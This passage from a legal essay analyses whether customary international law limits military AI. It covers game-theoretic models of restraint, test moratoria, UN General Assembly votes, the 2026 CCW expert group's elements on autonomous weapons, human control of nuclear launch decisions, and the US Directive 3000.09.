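Keeping the check forever is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + …, or 3/(1 − *d*). Dropping it is worth 4 this year and 2 in every later year, or 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). The first sum is at least as large as the second when *d* is 0.5 or more, so a government that cares at least half as much about next year as about this one loses nothing by keeping the check.

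That calculation assumes that B always notices a breach. Now let *p* be the chance that B detects a breach in a given year. If B misses it, B keeps its own check and A can go back to getting 3 a year. Cheating is therefore less risky, and restraint requires *d* to be at least 1/(1 + *p*). The last column of the next table repeats the calculation for a faster weapon, where the state that drops the check alone gets 5 and the other gets 0.

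| Chance of detecting a breach in a year | Weight needed on next year if cheating brings 4 | Weight needed if cheating brings 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Almost any government in peacetime would meet the requirement in the top row, but one that is losing a war or expects to lose office may not meet the more demanding requirement in the bottom row. This is a problem for the second candidate rule, human judgement and control, because that check matters most during a war.

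The model leaves out false alarms, so it makes restraint look easier to sustain than it is. If B wrongly concludes that A has dropped its check, restraint collapses even though neither state cheated. Patience on both sides makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two states that each expect the other to drop the check will both drop it. Norman and Trachtman see a role for custom here in defining what counts as keeping the bargain, but a standard as loose as "context-appropriate" control would do this poorly.

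### Punishment, reputation and habit

Abandoning a useful rule forever over one breach is wasteful, and states would be tempted to resume cooperating. Norman and Trachtman also consider a milder response called penance, in which the offender regains the other state's cooperation by keeping the rule for one round while the other does not. With payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 2 and certain detection, penance also works when *d* is at least 0.5.

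Under humanitarian law, a state generally may not abandon rules that protect civilians because its enemy has done so. The model does not capture this restriction. If the human check is a legal duty of that kind, B could not lawfully drop its own check to punish A, so the threat that sustains the bargain in the example would be unlawful. B would have to respond in another field, such as trade, arms sales or intelligence sharing. Norman and Trachtman's model allows for this, because states deal with each other on many subjects and can use a strong relationship in one to support a weak rule in another.

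Whether cooperation gets harder as more states join, as Goldsmith and Posner feared, depends on the payoffs. As membership grows, leaving a shared technical standard becomes less attractive, but cheating on a price-fixing cartel becomes more profitable. Restraint on weapon speed looks more like the cartel, because an army that drops its human check gains an edge over every rival that keeps one.

Andrew Guzman's *Saving Customary International Law* also defends custom on the assumption that states act rationally, but it gives more weight to reputation. In his account, a state that breaks what others regard as law finds it harder to win their trust later. A hidden breach does not damage a state's reputation, so this argument also depends on detection.

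Other scholars think that rules can change what states want. In a 1998 article, the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described three stages: campaigners persuade a first group of governments, many others follow once perhaps a third of states have joined, and eventually people stop questioning the norm. Harold Koh, an American international lawyer, argued in 1997 that governments come to obey rules by arguing about them and writing them into domestic law and procedure. If an air force has trained its officers for years to confirm every target, some of them will object when a minister proposes ending the practice, even if no foreign government would ever find out.

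This is the best answer to the problem of weak detection, but it works only where lawyers and officers have some influence. Armies can also get used to a low standard as easily as to a high one.

### Two freedoms that spread quickly

The continental shelf doctrine is famous for becoming custom quickly, but it still took about thirteen years and a written text, the 1958 convention. Mexico made its own claim within weeks of Truman's proclamation on the shelf in September 1945. In 1947 Chile and Peru went further and claimed rights over the sea out to 200 miles, and the United States protested. In 1951 Lord Asquith, the arbitrator in an Abu Dhabi oil dispute, still found too many gaps in the doctrine to call it settled law.

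Custom allowing satellites to pass over other countries formed faster. States have sovereignty over their airspace, but in 1957 no rule defined where airspace ended. The Soviet satellite Sputnik passed over much of the world that October without anyone's permission, and no government protested. The Eisenhower administration was partly relieved, because it planned to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit and now had a precedent. In 1961 the General Assembly unanimously declared outer space free for all states to explore and use, and a treaty followed in 1967. Manfred Lachs, a judge in the North Sea case, cited this history in his dissent to show that custom can form quickly.

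Other states' silence about Sputnik was much stronger evidence of acceptance than silence about cyber operations is. Sputnik broadcast a radio signal that amateurs could pick up, so every government knew what the Soviet Union had done and could have objected.

Both rules gave states a freedom, and in Goldsmith and Posner's terms both look largely like coincidence of interest. A coastal state gained oil by claiming its shelf and lost little when a distant country claimed another one. A state could use either freedom without trusting other states or checking what they did. Most of the limits on military AI would require states to give something up, and several would require them to trust rivals they cannot inspect. The quick route to customary law may therefore favour states that oppose limits. A military power that openly used autonomous weapons against people and met no protest would be following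 the Sputnik precedent far more closely than any campaign for a ban could.

### Can custom be instant?

In a 1965 article, the international lawyer Bin Cheng asked whether the General Assembly's resolutions on outer space had produced "instant" customary law. He argued that custom has only one essential element, *opinio juris*, and that practice is merely evidence of it. In his view, a rule could exist among states almost as soon as they clearly express a shared conviction that it is law.

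The courts have not accepted instant custom, and the International Law Commission rejects it outright. The French lawyer Prosper Weil warned in 1983 that loosening the criteria for sources of law would let majorities impose rules on states that had never accepted them. A simpler objection is that a state can easily vote for a rule and then break it, as Iraq did when it used chemical weapons after voting against them in 1969.

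Cheng's own example can be explained without his theory. By the time the Assembly adopted its fuller declaration on space in December 1963, satellites had been crossing borders for six years and the states beneath them had allowed it. His theory would do little to support a ban on autonomous weapons, because it requires a shared conviction, and the United States and Russia, among others, have not expressed one.

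### Pledges not to test

Two moratoria on weapons tests are closer to the proposed limits on AI, because they involve states refraining from an action. In the first, governments promise not to destroy a satellite with a missile launched from the ground, the sea or the air. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) counts 16 destructive anti-satellite tests since 1968, which left more than 6,300 pieces of debris. After Russia blew up one of its own satellites in November 2021, seven people aboard the International Space Station had to shelter in their capsules.

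In April 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite (DA-ASAT) missile tests, and hoped the pledge would become an international norm. That December the General Assembly supported the idea by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. China and Russia voted against and India abstained, according to SpaceNews (2023). The Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* lists 37 other countries that have made the pledge. But only four states have ever carried out such a test, and the United States is the only one of them to have joined, so the other 37 have promised not to do something they have never done.

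The United States gives up little by making the pledge. As the Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted, the pledge's wording does not stop a state from developing these missiles or testing them without destroying a satellite. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that destructive tests have little military value, since a state has other ways to show that its missiles work and the debris threatens its own satellites. This supports a coincidence-of-interest reading. The moratorium is therefore little evidence of whether states would give up a weapon they really wanted.

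American support has since become less visible. In July 2026 Washington told a UN working group that it preferred voluntary rules in space and listed seven proposals, none of which mentioned the pledge, according to the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome*. Congress has never written the pledge into law, so any administration can drop it. In September the United States acknowledged that it operates weapons in orbit, according to CNA's *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race* (2026). CBS News published *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon* in December. Neither report alone shows a broken promise, because the pledge does not cover weapons in orbit and China never made it.

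The halt in nuclear explosive testing has lasted longer and includes more of the states that matter. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and then declared moratoria. As of early 2026, the last test any state had announced was North Korea's in September 2017.

A treaty explains part of this restraint. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force because 44 named states must ratify it and nine ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. But a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose before it enters into force, so these three may feel bound by their signatures rather than by custom. India and Pakistan never signed, so their restraint is a better test of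 whether custom binds states, but India describes its moratorium as voluntary.

The halt also looks conditional. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary later said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. President Putin, who had said that Russia would test if the United States did, asked his officials for proposals on preparing for tests. A state in the worked example behaves the same way, keeping to a bargain for as long as the other side does. Conditional restraint can last for decades, but it is poor evidence that a state believes the law forbids it to test.

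Violations are much easier to detect in both cases than they would be under a rule requiring a human check, because no network of sensors could reveal whether an officer or a program confirmed a target. Anyone with good radar can see a destroyed satellite, and the test-ban treaty has a network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories to detect explosions around the world. Very small explosions are harder to detect. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret test in June 2020. China denied it, and the treaty's organisation said its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time.

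Nuclear testing also shows that a state can bind itself through public promises. Australia and New Zealand sued France in 1973 over its atmospheric tests in the South Pacific. The International Court of Justice held in 1974 that France had to keep its promises to stop, because it had made them intending to be bound. The court did not need to decide whether customary law banned the tests. A state could make the same kind of promise about autonomous weapons without a treaty or any other state's agreement. But the promise would bind only that state, and a cautious government would probably word it as policy rather than as a legal commitment.

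### Norms that form through use

The political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argued in a 2018 article and a 2022 book that armies create social norms by designing and using weapons, often before diplomats discuss them. Social norms are shared, mostly unspoken ideas of what is appropriate. In their view, the way armies use automated weapons has gradually changed what counts as enough human control, often for the worse.

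Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, traces this through three kinds of system, of which air defences are the oldest. Navies began to automate them in the 1960s because crews could not react quickly enough to low-flying missiles, and 89 states now operate some type of air defence. Automation changed the crew's role from controlling the weapon to supervising it. Crews may have nothing to do for hours, then only a few seconds to approve or stop an attack, using a system they do not fully understand. Bode connects such problems to the shooting down of three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and to two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003.

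Loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to strike, weaken human control further. The anti-personnel models Bode examined can fly for between 15 minutes and six hours, with ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres, so the user may not know at launch what they will hit. Decision-support systems are used earlier, when officers choose what to attack, and may lead them to trust the software over their own judgement. A person formally remains in charge in all three cases, but Bode concludes that states have come to treat reduced control as good enough without ever having decided to.

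The evidence that humans often have little control over these systems is persuasive. It is less certain that this practice establishes a norm, because an army may use a system without thinking its safeguards adequate. The accidents also support more than one conclusion. In 1988 the computers on the American cruiser *Vincennes* correctly showed an Iranian airliner climbing, but the crew believed it was diving towards them. This supports Bode's point that complex systems confuse the people who supervise them, but it also supports the argument, made by Jensen among others, that human judgement is not always the safer choice.

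A social norm of this kind is not customary law, because it forms through habit rather than acceptance as law. Few governments have said publicly that an operator with two seconds to decide satisfies the law. Decades of minimal supervision therefore cannot by themselves lower an existing legal duty.

They can still influence the law indirectly. Attackers must take "feasible" precautions, and lawyers judge feasibility partly by what armies normally do. A phrase such as "context-appropriate" control would leave even more room for existing habits to shape what the law requires. If the second candidate rule is new, its supporters would also need to show a general practice of stricter supervision, which is harder when actual supervision is thin.

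Silence is probably best read as acceptance in the case of the guns that defend ships against missiles. Navies have used these guns openly since the late 1970s, and other states have had ample chance to object. Their silence, like the silence when Sputnik passed over their territory, suggests that they accept this use as lawful. Silence is much weaker evidence that states accept weapons that target people, because governments rarely reveal how those weapons choose their targets.

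## Votes, pledges and negotiated texts on military AI

Armies reveal little about how their systems choose targets, so most of the public evidence on military AI consists of texts that governments have voted for, endorsed or negotiated. Nearly every state has supported at least one of these texts, but few of them contain legal duties, and those duties mostly restate older law.

### Votes in the General Assembly

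Between 2023 and 2025 the General Assembly adopted three resolutions on autonomous weapons. In 2024 it also adopted one on AI in the military domain, which covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. Drafts on these subjects go first to the First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament, and the full Assembly votes some weeks later. The committee votes were as follows.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | Votes of major powers |
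|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241, autonomous weapons (2023) | 164 | 5 | 8 | United States for; Russia and India against; China abstained |
| 79/62, autonomous weapons (2024) | 161 | 3 | 13 | United States for; Russia against; China and India abstained |
| 79/239, AI in the military domain (2024) | 165 | 2 | 6 | United States for; Russia against |
| 80/57, autonomous weapons (2025) | 156 | 5 | 8 | United States and Russia against; China abstained |

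The totals for resolution 80/57 come from *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), published by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. The slow fall from 164 to 156 votes probably means little, because attendance varies. In the full Assembly, support rose from 152 votes in 2023 to 166 in 2024.

The most important change was in the vote of the United States, which supported the first two resolutions on autonomous weapons under President Biden but opposed the third in 2025, the first year of President Trump's second term. Russia voted against all three and China abstained each time, so none of the three largest military powers supported the 2025 resolution. Under the International Court of Justice's test for resolutions, 13 negative votes and abstentions out of 169 would hardly count as "substantial numbers". But the practice behind a customary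 rule must include the states most involved in the activity, and here states that are building the weapons did not support the resolution.

Governments' reasons for opposition also matter, and some objected to the forum. India said in 2023 that a second process in New York would undercut the talks in Geneva. Russia told the preparatory meeting for the CCW's 2026 Review Conference that discussing these weapons anywhere else would be counterproductive, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). A state can hold that view and still accept a customary rule. But Russia also said it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions.

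### What the resolutions require

A UN General Assembly resolution has a preamble, which sets out the background, and numbered operative paragraphs, in which the Assembly decides or requests something. All the legal statements in resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), are in the preamble. There, the Assembly affirms that international law applies to autonomous weapons systems and reaffirms that any weapon that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law "must not be used". It also stresses "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force".

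Only the second statement is worded as a prohibition, and it is nearly a tautology, since a weapon that nobody can use lawfully is already unlawful to use. The third is closest to the second candidate rule, on human judgement and control, but a state can consider the role of humans important without accepting a duty to preserve it.

In the four operative paragraphs of resolution 80/57, the Assembly asks for a comprehensive approach, stresses the urgency of the problem, calls on the CCW's parties to complete their work "with a view to future negotiations", and puts the subject on its agenda for 2026. These paragraphs are procedural, like the resolutions of 2023 and 2024, and create no duty of conduct in war. In 1961, by contrast, the Assembly declared that using nuclear weapons would violate the UN Charter. Even a unanimous vote for 80/57 would have shown mainly that states wanted the Geneva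 talks to continue.

Resolution 79/239 is better evidence of law. In its first operative paragraph, the Assembly affirmed that international law, including humanitarian law, applies throughout the life cycle of AI in the military domain. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it. The resolution strongly supports the first candidate rule, that existing humanitarian law applies, and extends it to the targeting software that talks on autonomous weapons leave out. A successor resolution in 2025 arranged informal exchanges in Geneva for the following year. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, count these recent UN discussions as an additional forum for norms on military AI. Governments can state their legal views there, but so far they have not agreed on a rule.

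### Principles and pledges

The CCW's parties began expert meetings on autonomous weapons after a 2013 decision, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they reached their first substantial agreement, a set of eleven guiding principles. The parties include the United States, Russia, China and India, and they adopted the principles by consensus, so none of them objected.

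The principles use verbs of differing force, a pattern that recurs in later texts. Humanitarian law "continues to apply fully". States "must" retain human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, since they cannot transfer accountability to machines. They must also determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful, "in accordance with" their obligations under international law, a phrase that leaves open whether states outside Additional Protocol I have any such obligation. Interaction between people and machines only "should" ensure compliance with the law. The parties therefore agreed in 2019 that humans are responsible for attacks, but not that the law requires any particular degree of human control.

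Groups of states have also made pledges outside the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and the United States drew up the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy.

| Text | States endorsing it | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, REAIM summit in The Hague, February 2023 | About 60, including the United States and China | Israel attended but did not endorse it; the hosts did not invite Russia |
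| American Political Declaration, final version of November 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | China, Russia and India |
| Blueprint for Action, REAIM summit in Seoul, September 2024 | About 60, including the United States | China |
| Commitments at the REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending | The United States and China |

None of these texts is legally binding. The American declaration, the most detailed of them, lists measures that endorsing states believe governments "should" take, including training personnel, testing systems under realistic conditions, and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. It presents legal reviews as good practice, giving them as an example of an appropriate step, and does not say that custom requires them. Such a statement would have been valuable evidence for the fourth candidate rule, on weapons reviews,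 because the United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I.

The drop in endorsements at A Coruña is a political setback for the summits, but it is weak evidence of what states believe the law requires. Governments may refuse a voluntary pledge because they dislike its details or its sponsors, or because they want to remain free to act. Even those that endorse one are promising to behave in a certain way without saying that the law obliges them to. The pledges could still contribute to customary law later if states change their military manuals to match them and describe the changes as legal requirements.

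### The elements of September 2026

The Group of Governmental Experts came closest to agreed rules in its final report for 2024 to 2026. Its mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a draft as states commented. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists versions from December 2025 and from June, July and 3 September 2026. The group adopted the report by consensus. The official date of adoption is 4 September, but the chair had stopped the clock and the meeting ended early on 5 September.

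The comparison with GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft, shows what the group gave up and what it kept.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Text of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Using a weapon that cannot comply with IHL | "Prohibited" | Kept as a restriction |
| Making, acquiring or transferring such a weapon | States "shall refrain" | Deleted |
| The human part in using the weapon | Context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" | A requirement of "control and human judgment" |
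| Legal reviews | "Should", in addition to existing legal duties | "Must", with allowance for states' differing obligations |
| Ethical considerations | States "should" have due regard to them | Deleted |
| Law that the weapon's use must respect | International law, "in particular IHL" | IHL, or the international law applicable in armed conflict |

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) attributes the weakening to certain states, including Russia and the United States. It reports that the group also removed references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The ICRC had particularly valued the last four requirements. In a working paper on the July draft, the ICRC (2026) argued that these requirements, together with a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate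 and limit, put the customary ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. The chair told the preparatory meeting that the adopted text still requires that a weapon's use and anticipated effects can be understood, which keeps part of the idea in looser wording.

The two accounts of the text also differ on its scope. In Human Rights Watch's reading, the group narrowed the applicable law to IHL alone, whereas the chair spoke of "international law applicable in armed conflict". The chair's phrase follows the CCW's preamble, and the United States proposed similar wording in an earlier debate, according to the United Nations transcript. The phrase may be wider than IHL. Panama argued in that debate that human rights law and customary law also apply in armed conflict.

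### Restated law and advice

The paragraphs with "must" or "prohibited" mostly repeat duties that states already had. In the December draft, for example, states could not use autonomous weapons to attack civilians or cause unnecessary suffering, which customary law forbids with any weapon. States also had to suppress violations of humanitarian law and investigate incidents. The paragraphs with "should" contained advice, which included realistic testing, training, understandable controls for operators, and steps against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

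Turkey identified paragraphs 31, 32, 34, 37, 41 and 42 as mandatory in the text as it stood shortly before adoption, though it did not present the list as complete. According to the United Nations transcript, it said these paragraphs reflected existing obligations but denied that its consent acknowledged them as settled custom. Paragraph 37 concerns legal reviews, which in December were among the things that states "should" do. Their move to the mandatory paragraphs is one of the few places where the text grew stronger. The change supports the fourth candidate rule less than it seems to, because the chair had adjusted the wording on legal reviews to accommodate states whose obligations differ. For a state that is not party to Additional Protocol I, the paragraph leaves the question as it stood in 2019.

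Delegates chose these verbs with care, so they are better evidence than they would be in a summit communiqué. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the meeting on 3 September, the chair said that some delegations could not accept "shall" in the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons because it implies treaty language. He feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. He therefore deleted the paragraph and left it to possible future negotiations, which Austria and Brazil regretted. The deletion is weak evidence against a duty not to make such weapons, since the chair objected to "should" because some of the duties already existed.

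Several governments commented on the legal status of the whole text. France reminded colleagues that the text was not a treaty and that they had no mandate to negotiate one. Portugal said that the group was "not codifying or developing new international law". Switzerland wanted the text to preserve existing obligations under IHL "without weakening, qualifying, or interpreting them". If the text only preserves existing law, its mandatory paragraphs confirm old custom. The remarks are harder to reconcile with a claim that the advisory paragraphs are becoming law.

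The adopted definition also leaves room for dispute. Paragraph 25 covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without a human operator intervening. The December draft required the components to be "functionally integrated". Aurel Sari illustrates the difference in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) with a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station would not have been part of the weapon under the old wording. The new wording might include it, along with sensors and software in a network whose parts change roles from one attack to the next. A state might then have to review equipment that is not a weapon.

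Before adoption, the chair put some shared understandings on the record. The definition depends on what a system can do, not what its designers intended. It covers a system that is given a category of targets by a person and decides which objects in that category to strike. A specific group that officers have identified, such as a particular formation, is treated differently. These distinctions are useful, but the definition is provisional, and the parties may still change it or exclude certain types of system. A rule whose subject can still be revised has a weakness much like that of the equidistance article in the North Sea case.

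The elements give even less support to the third candidate rule, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The December draft contained no such ban, only advice to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects", which would have excluded people as targets if states had followed it literally. By the last week of talks, the ICRC was asking the group to restore a narrower limit from an earlier version, under which states would use these weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A house that soldiers are using would not qualify, since it may be civilian again by the time the weapon strikes.

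### "Control and human judgment"

States argued longest over the wording on the human role. For years drafts had used the phrase "human judgement and control", meaning that a human exercises both. In the final week the chair proposed "control and human judgment". In that version "human" describes only the judgment, so some of the control could come from the machine's design or settings.

The debate shows that governments understood this. Israel said that the old phrase could suggest ongoing human control over a system in operation, and that people could exercise judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to activate. Britain supported the change because human mechanisms are "only one facet" of the controls that compliance with IHL may require. Greece and Canada preferred the old order but accepted the new one, Greece because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.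 Bangladesh worried that a reference to controlling a weapon "directly or indirectly" might reduce the human role to something remote or procedural.

Singapore objected to another proposal, that people should remain able to act on their judgement throughout a system's operation. An air-defence system may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile, and Singapore doubted that anyone could intervene meaningfully in that time. It added that constant control contradicts the idea of autonomy.

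The ICRC was closer to Singapore on this point than one might expect. It agreed that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. In its view, the law requires control over the weapon's effects in a particular attack, meaning that the user must be able to anticipate, direct and limit them. It said this requirement follows from existing rules and is not a new standard. Canada similarly described judgement as the human role in deciding which actions will keep an attack's anticipated effects lawful, and said those actions could be taken before or during the attack.

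The remaining disagreement concerns the practical measures. The December draft advised states to limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements. It also advised them to stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, and to ensure that someone could deactivate it in time or that it could disable itself. The ICRC insisted that such measures are a minimum and cannot be optional, though their details will vary. It argued that they reflect what armies already do with existing weapons. Canada said it did not believe the measures were existing or cumulative obligations. Bangladesh complained that wording such as "can limit" risked turning safeguards into options.

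The best-supported version of the second candidate rule is therefore modest. A human must judge whether an attack's expected effects will be lawful, and the armed force must have enough control to keep those effects lawful. Human Rights Watch, which wanted much more, reads the final report as affirming that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. No CCW party blocked that statement, and it goes further than the 2019 principles. It is the best evidence of *opinio juris* for the rule so far because it links control to legal compliance, not just to good policy.

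The consensus text still has limited value. A state that joined the consensus may have accepted a sentence it dislikes to save the rest. The text also gives a court no way to tell adequate control from inadequate control, and Russia maintains that states should decide the forms and methods of control for themselves. A commander who set a weapon's target category, looked at a map and launched it to operate for six hours could claim to have met the standard, and other governments could reasonably disagree.

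### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for negotiations had grown quickly in the year before the conference. In September 2025, Brazil read a statement for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76, of which 70 were parties to the CCW. Those 70 are a majority of the parties, but the consensus rule requires more than a majority.

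The conference ended at 4:30 on the morning of Saturday, 21 November. Russia had objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reports by Politico and NPR. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. European diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a hybrid document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany suggested an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol.

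The parties settled on a two-year mandate for the experts to "elaborate" an instrument under international humanitarian law in 2027 and 2028, which goes further than listing its possible elements. The decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. Jurist reported that the experts will draft the provisions first and then recommend either a protocol or a non-binding framework. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria had wanted more, but softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

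The choice of form will affect custom as well as treaty law. While negotiating a protocol, states may settle the wording of a rule that is still forming, as they did with the continental shelf in 1958. Under a non-binding framework, each government that complies could say it was following voluntary guidance, as many governments already say about the norms on cyber operations. The form remains open until 2028, so states can accept strong language in the drafts without admitting that it describes their legal duties.

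Campaigners were also encouraged by a total that Stop Killer Robots announced midway through the conference in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes it as the number of states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. The total, about half the UN's membership, is not directly comparable with the 76 of September, because openness is a weaker position than support. More importantly, it measures how many governments want or would consider a treaty, not how many believe that the law already limits these weapons.

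### Does asking for a treaty concede that no rule exists?

Opponents of a customary rule could argue that those 98 states would not want a treaty requiring human control if the law already required it. Some states made a similar argument in the nuclear case, and Judge Shahabuddeen answered it with the example of genocide.

States have ordinary reasons to write down a rule they already accept. Austria told the preparatory meeting that it wanted legal clarity, to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Panama described the work on human control as clarifying existing norms in the face of new technology. Bangladesh supports immediate negotiations on a treaty, but said that its preferred wording on the applicable law was not meant to expand obligations beyond what international law requires. The ICRC holds that human control over a weapon's effects follows from existing IHL,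 but still asks for a treaty. These positions are consistent. A treaty can also add inspections, reporting and definitions that custom would not supply.

Other arguments for a treaty can concede that no customary duty currently exists. According to Jurist, a majority of governments at the Review Conference maintained that states had not designed the existing laws of war for automated targeting decisions. A government that means the rules leave a gap concedes that no customary duty currently fills it, while one that means only that the rules are hard to apply concedes nothing. Press statements and short speeches seldom make clear which meaning a government intends.

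The effect of requesting a treaty depends on the candidate rule. A request does not weaken the first rule, since everyone agrees that IHL applies with or without a treaty. For human judgement and control, a request is compatible with existing law if the government says that it wants to clarify or strengthen a duty that already binds states. A request most weakens the case for a supposed ban on targeting people. The ICRC itself asks states to adopt that ban as a new rule, and a government that makes the same request would find it awkward to argue later that the ban was already custom. Supporters can avoid the problem by saying in their statements which proposals restate the law and which would change it.

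States that oppose a treaty face the opposite difficulty, because if they rely on existing law to avoid one, they cannot easily deny that existing law has some content. Russia argues that new restrictions are unnecessary because international law fully applies to these weapons, and it called human control "an important element" in ensuring compliance. Opponents of a treaty have therefore strengthened the first candidate rule more than many of its supporters have. But Russia leaves the form of control to each state, so its statement does little to define the second rule.

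### Human control of a nuclear launch

Rule five, that only humans may decide to launch nuclear weapons, has a different history. The states that matter most for it have made similar promises, but almost always as policy rather than as a legal obligation.

The United States wrote in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions on starting and ending nuclear use. Britain's defence AI strategy of the same year promised human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times. Together with France, the two countries told the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty that, consistent with "long-standing policy", they would maintain human control and involvement in decisions on nuclear use. They thus described the commitment as a matter of policy, and a policy alone is not *opinio juris*.

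China joined the group more loosely on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the United States and China had said this together. A "need" is stronger than a preference, but neither president said that it came from law. The statement also did not define control, provide a way to check compliance, or make any commitment to other countries. The intention to be bound that the Court found in France's promises to stop its nuclear tests would be difficult to find in a brief summary of a meeting between two leaders.

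With the Lima statement, four of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty had endorsed human control over nuclear decisions. Russia had not made a comparable commitment. Such promises have also been easy to leave out of other texts. The first version of the American Political Declaration, in February 2023, included a call for states to maintain this control, but the final version that November did not.

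In autumn 2025 the First Committee sent the UN General Assembly a draft resolution on the "possible risks" of integrating AI into the systems that states use to command nuclear forces. It called for humans to keep control of such systems. The committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the United States and Russia voted against it. Almost a third of the states taking part voted against it or abstained, far more than on any of the resolutions on autonomous weapons. In 1996 the International Court of Justice treated opposition on that scale as a reason not to infer a customary rule.

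Washington had promised three years before the vote not to let a computer start a nuclear war, so the vote doesn't show that it wants to. Nuclear powers often resist General Assembly resolutions on how they run their arsenals. A state can be willing to keep a human in charge but unwilling to let other states treat that as an obligation. Custom depends on states accepting the obligation, and the vote suggests that this acceptance is missing.

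The nuclear rule has clearer content than the second candidate rule, on human judgement and control, but weaker legal support. Governments can argue indefinitely about how much control over a drone is enough, whereas a person either decides to launch a nuclear missile or does not, although a false warning from an AI system could still distort the decision. The CCW's parties have at least agreed on a sentence that links human judgement and control to compliance with the law. The nuclear powers have made no such link in their statements on launch decisions.

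States could make human control of nuclear weapons a binding rule without a new treaty. Humanitarian law governs nuclear weapons too, so if it requires a human to judge the effects of an attack before it begins, that duty must also apply to an attack with a nuclear missile. A customary duty of human judgement would therefore cover nuclear weapons, although the elements negotiated under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) would not, because that convention covers only conventional weapons. A nuclear power that cited this duty as its reason for keeping humans in charge would supply evidence both for the duty and for a rule requiring human control of nuclear weapons.

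## National rules and conduct in war

National rules and wartime conduct carry more weight as state practice than most of the texts negotiated in Geneva and New York, because a government risks little by voting at the UN but can lose time, money or an advantage in battle by restricting its own armed forces. But keeping humans in control of weapons is evidence of *opinio juris* only if a state does so because it thinks international law requires it. Most of the main military powers describe human control as policy rather than as a legal obligation.

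### The American directive

The United States has published the most detailed rules of any major power. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines autonomous weapons much as the ICRC does. It also defines semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" in their use.

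Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the forces receive them. Some systems are exempt, including human-supervised guns that defend ships and bases against sudden attack. The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the approval process, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

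The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* "establishes policy", and its standard of human judgement is part of that policy. For combat, it requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care and "in accordance with the law of war". The directive thus supports the first candidate rule, that IHL applies, as law, but supports the second, human judgement and control, only as policy.

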